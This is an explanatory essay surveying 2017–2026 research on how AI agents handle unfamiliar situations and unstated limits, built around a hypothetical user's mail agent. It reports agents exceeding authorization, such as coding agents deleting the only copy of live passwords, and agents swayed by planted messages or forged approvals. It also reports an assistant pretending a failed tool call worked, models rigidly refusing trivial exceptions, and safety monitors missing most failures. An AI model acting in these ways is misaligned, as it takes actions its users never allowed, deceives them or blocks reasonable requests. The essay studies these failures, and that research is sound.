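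The degree of unfamiliarity matters a good deal. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. On slightly unfamiliar text, 58.8% of sentences contained an error, falling to roughly 15% to 25% when the model answered only for the small share of sentences it was most confident about. On very unfamiliar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no measure of confidence could isolate a usefully large group of correct ones. An agent that escalates when its confidence is low may therefore handle a new kind of newsletter but not its first legal dispute.

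None of these studies involved a person's boundaries, which might carry over to new situations better than names or images do. Wu and colleagues measured how much each participant's willingness to share data varied between domains such as travel and finance. The standard deviation of the sharing rate was below 0.1 for 46.3% of people, so an agent could learn a fair amount about their choices in one domain from their choices in another. It was 0.2 or more for 26.6%. The user whose answers the model predicted only 49% of the time was among the least consistent. *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) is more encouraging. Its model of an individual's privacy concerns beat the alternatives even when moved to a new domain, though it may not have been accurate enough to act on.

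Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures don't establish whether inferred boundaries hold in new domains. They held out individual questions rather than whole domains, so their model usually had other decisions from the same domain. *CIDER* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which a model sees a person's decisions in up to six scenarios and predicts that person's decisions in a new one.

An agent could also check separately whether a request is unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on safety classifiers in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained the classifiers on conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the classifiers could catch them. In one example, every software call in the training data succeeded, but in the test a call failed and the assistant pretended it had worked.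 The classifier missed the deception because it had learned that conversations with software calls were safe.

The researchers added detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is. One measures how surprising the text is to a language model. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance,

distance(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the conversation inside the model, μ is the average list for the training conversations, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary together. Adding both detectors raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. This was a bigger gain than they got from a classifier 20 times as large, but more than half of the failures still got through.

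Such detectors also flag new things that are harmless. That is less of a problem for a personal agent, which can ask the user about the first court notice and treat later ones as familiar. But a detector would still miss the receipt for Ruth's laptop if it looked like all her other receipts.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests what current agents do when the user hasn't spelled out every limit. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized. They turned each into a task, then created 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. An agent could complete all 286 tasks without overstepping, but nothing blocked it from overstepping, and it could ask a simulated user questions.

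Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% for one version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one version of GLM 5.3. Completion rates and overstep rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and framework. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each combination, agents overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs.

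Each task contains one of 14 "situational triggers", which are pressures that could lead an agent to overstep:

| Source | Trigger |
|---|---|
| User's instructions | The instruction leaves its extent unclear |
| User's instructions | A phrase has two plausible meanings |
| User's instructions | An expired instruction still seems to apply |
| User's instructions | Goals conflict and the user hasn't ranked them |
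| User's instructions | A standing setting conflicts with a new request |
| Surroundings | Information from another session looks relevant |
| Surroundings | A large amount of material obscures an earlier limit |
| Surroundings | Something outside the task sits next to it |
| Surroundings | The permitted route takes more steps than a shortcut |
| Surroundings | Software has changed but its documentation hasn't |
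| Surroundings | A social change brings an unwritten norm into play |
| Surroundings | Somebody without authority makes the action sound reasonable |
| Attack | A planted message orders the action |
| Attack | A forged policy or approval seems to permit it |

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when the trigger was an ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when it was an attack (17.6%). Developers have worked hard on defences against planted instructions, which may explain part of the difference. In another 91 pairs, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

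More reasoning did not clearly reduce overstepping. The average overstep rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Longer reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but it can also give the agent more chances to justify an exception.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. This is only an association. The researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, but agents may still have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to see. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked its first question only after it had first overstepped. Unlike real users, the simulated user was always available and consistently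 refused unauthorized proposals.

The benchmark tests whether agents follow stated instructions, not whether they learn boundaries, because the agents had no record of a user's past approvals and refusals. Such a record might have prevented some oversteps and caused others, if agents assumed an old approval covered a new action. The 19.2% figure also doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures.

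Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures in coding in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, how often agents overstepped depended heavily on the product. They overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which ran with their permission checks off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

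OpenHands was also one of the frameworks in AuthorizationBench, where its overstep rate was 18.1%, close to the 19.7% and 19.6% of the other two, so its advantage in the coding test doesn't show that it is much safer in general. That advantage probably came from how often it stopped to ask, which a different setup can change.

Qu and colleagues also tested 76 paired scenarios with and without a statement of what the agent may touch. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's overstep rate from 0.0% to 17.1% when it ran GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% when it ran Sonnet 4.6. The agents were evidently better at obeying a stated limit than at working one out. However, the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. When they varied other features of the tasks as well, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found oversteps in 19.51% of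 harmless coding tasks, but its method searches for scenarios that provoke them.

### How written rules fail on new cases

Written rules can avoid some of these failures by stating the limit, but they also have trouble with new cases, partly because they leave gaps. *Policy Maps* (2024) describes how hard it is to capture the details of desired behaviour in written principles. As a result, the policy a model carries out can differ seriously from the one the author intended.

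The other problem is reading a rule too literally. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave the same decisions to 303 people and 13 language models. In one scenario, a friend asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. 92.3% of people bought it, while the models nearly always refused. People also adjusted to the size of the exception: 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside. The models nearly always refused both.

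These models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer yes or no, while a real agent could message the friend. Refusing to overspend by a cent is a fairly minor error, and Ruth can at least predict it. If her agent makes its own exceptions, she has to trust its judgment of which ones are small.

Training on human decisions made the models more flexible. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average. Training on 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario reduced the gap to 29.3 points, while training on 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. The explanations also helped in scenarios the model hadn't trained on, where the gap was 23.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved about as much without explanations, so they aren't always necessary. Still, these results suggest that an agent could learn more about new cases from "No, I may need that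 for my taxes" than from "No" alone. However, the models learned what a group of Americans would typically do, and a particular user may mean a limit exactly as written.

An agent can also overstep by taking a permission literally, as when Ruth lets it delete old receipts and forgets to make an exception for warranties.

### Reading a rule as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early way to handle situations that a designer failed to anticipate. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She writes an objective that scores only dirt, grass and the target, because she expects the robot to meet nothing else. If the robot then comes across lava and treats her objective as complete, it may drive straight into it.

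The researchers instead treat the objective as evidence about what Alice wants in the places she had in mind. They assume that

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β·V),

where V is how well a robot following the stated objective would do in those places, judged by the true objective. As in Jeon and colleagues' model of choice, β measures how reliably the person chooses. There was no lava where Alice expected the robot to work, so V is the same whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. Her failure to mention lava is therefore no evidence that it is safe. The robot keeps both possibilities and picks the path whose worst result, across all the plausible objectives, is best.

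The same reasoning applies to Ruth's receipts. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she wants to delete all old receipts and that she wants to keep receipts for items under warranty. If she wrote her rule while looking at receipts for lunches and taxis, she would have written the same words either way, so the probabilities stay at 50%. Now suppose she was looking at several warranty receipts, and there was a 90% chance she would have mentioned them if she wanted to keep them. Her silence is then ten times as likely if she wants to delete everything, so the probability of that rises to 91%. The agent can tell these two cases apart only if it knows what she was looking at when she wrote the rule.

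In simulations, robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they had a separate signal for each type of terrain. They also did fairly well with raw sensor readings and no signal for lava. They did worse when the objective relied on a classifier that sorted everything into grass, dirt or target. The robots then had to find a way of scoring the raw readings that would produce the same behaviour, and also work out where that scoring was uncertain. Robots that followed the objective literally also did worse with the classifier, because it was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for the target. A mail agent that files every purchase under "receipt" could make a similar mistake.

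Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid anything new, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method works only if the robot considers some objective close to the true one, much as the smallest covering set is safe only if the true boundary belongs to the assumed class. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the method in that direction.

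*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate objective for each environment and treats each one as evidence about a single underlying goal. This was easier for designers and gave better results than writing one objective for all the environments. Ruth could likewise write one rule while looking at her receipts and another while looking at her client email, and her agent could store each rule with the messages she was looking at when she wrote it.
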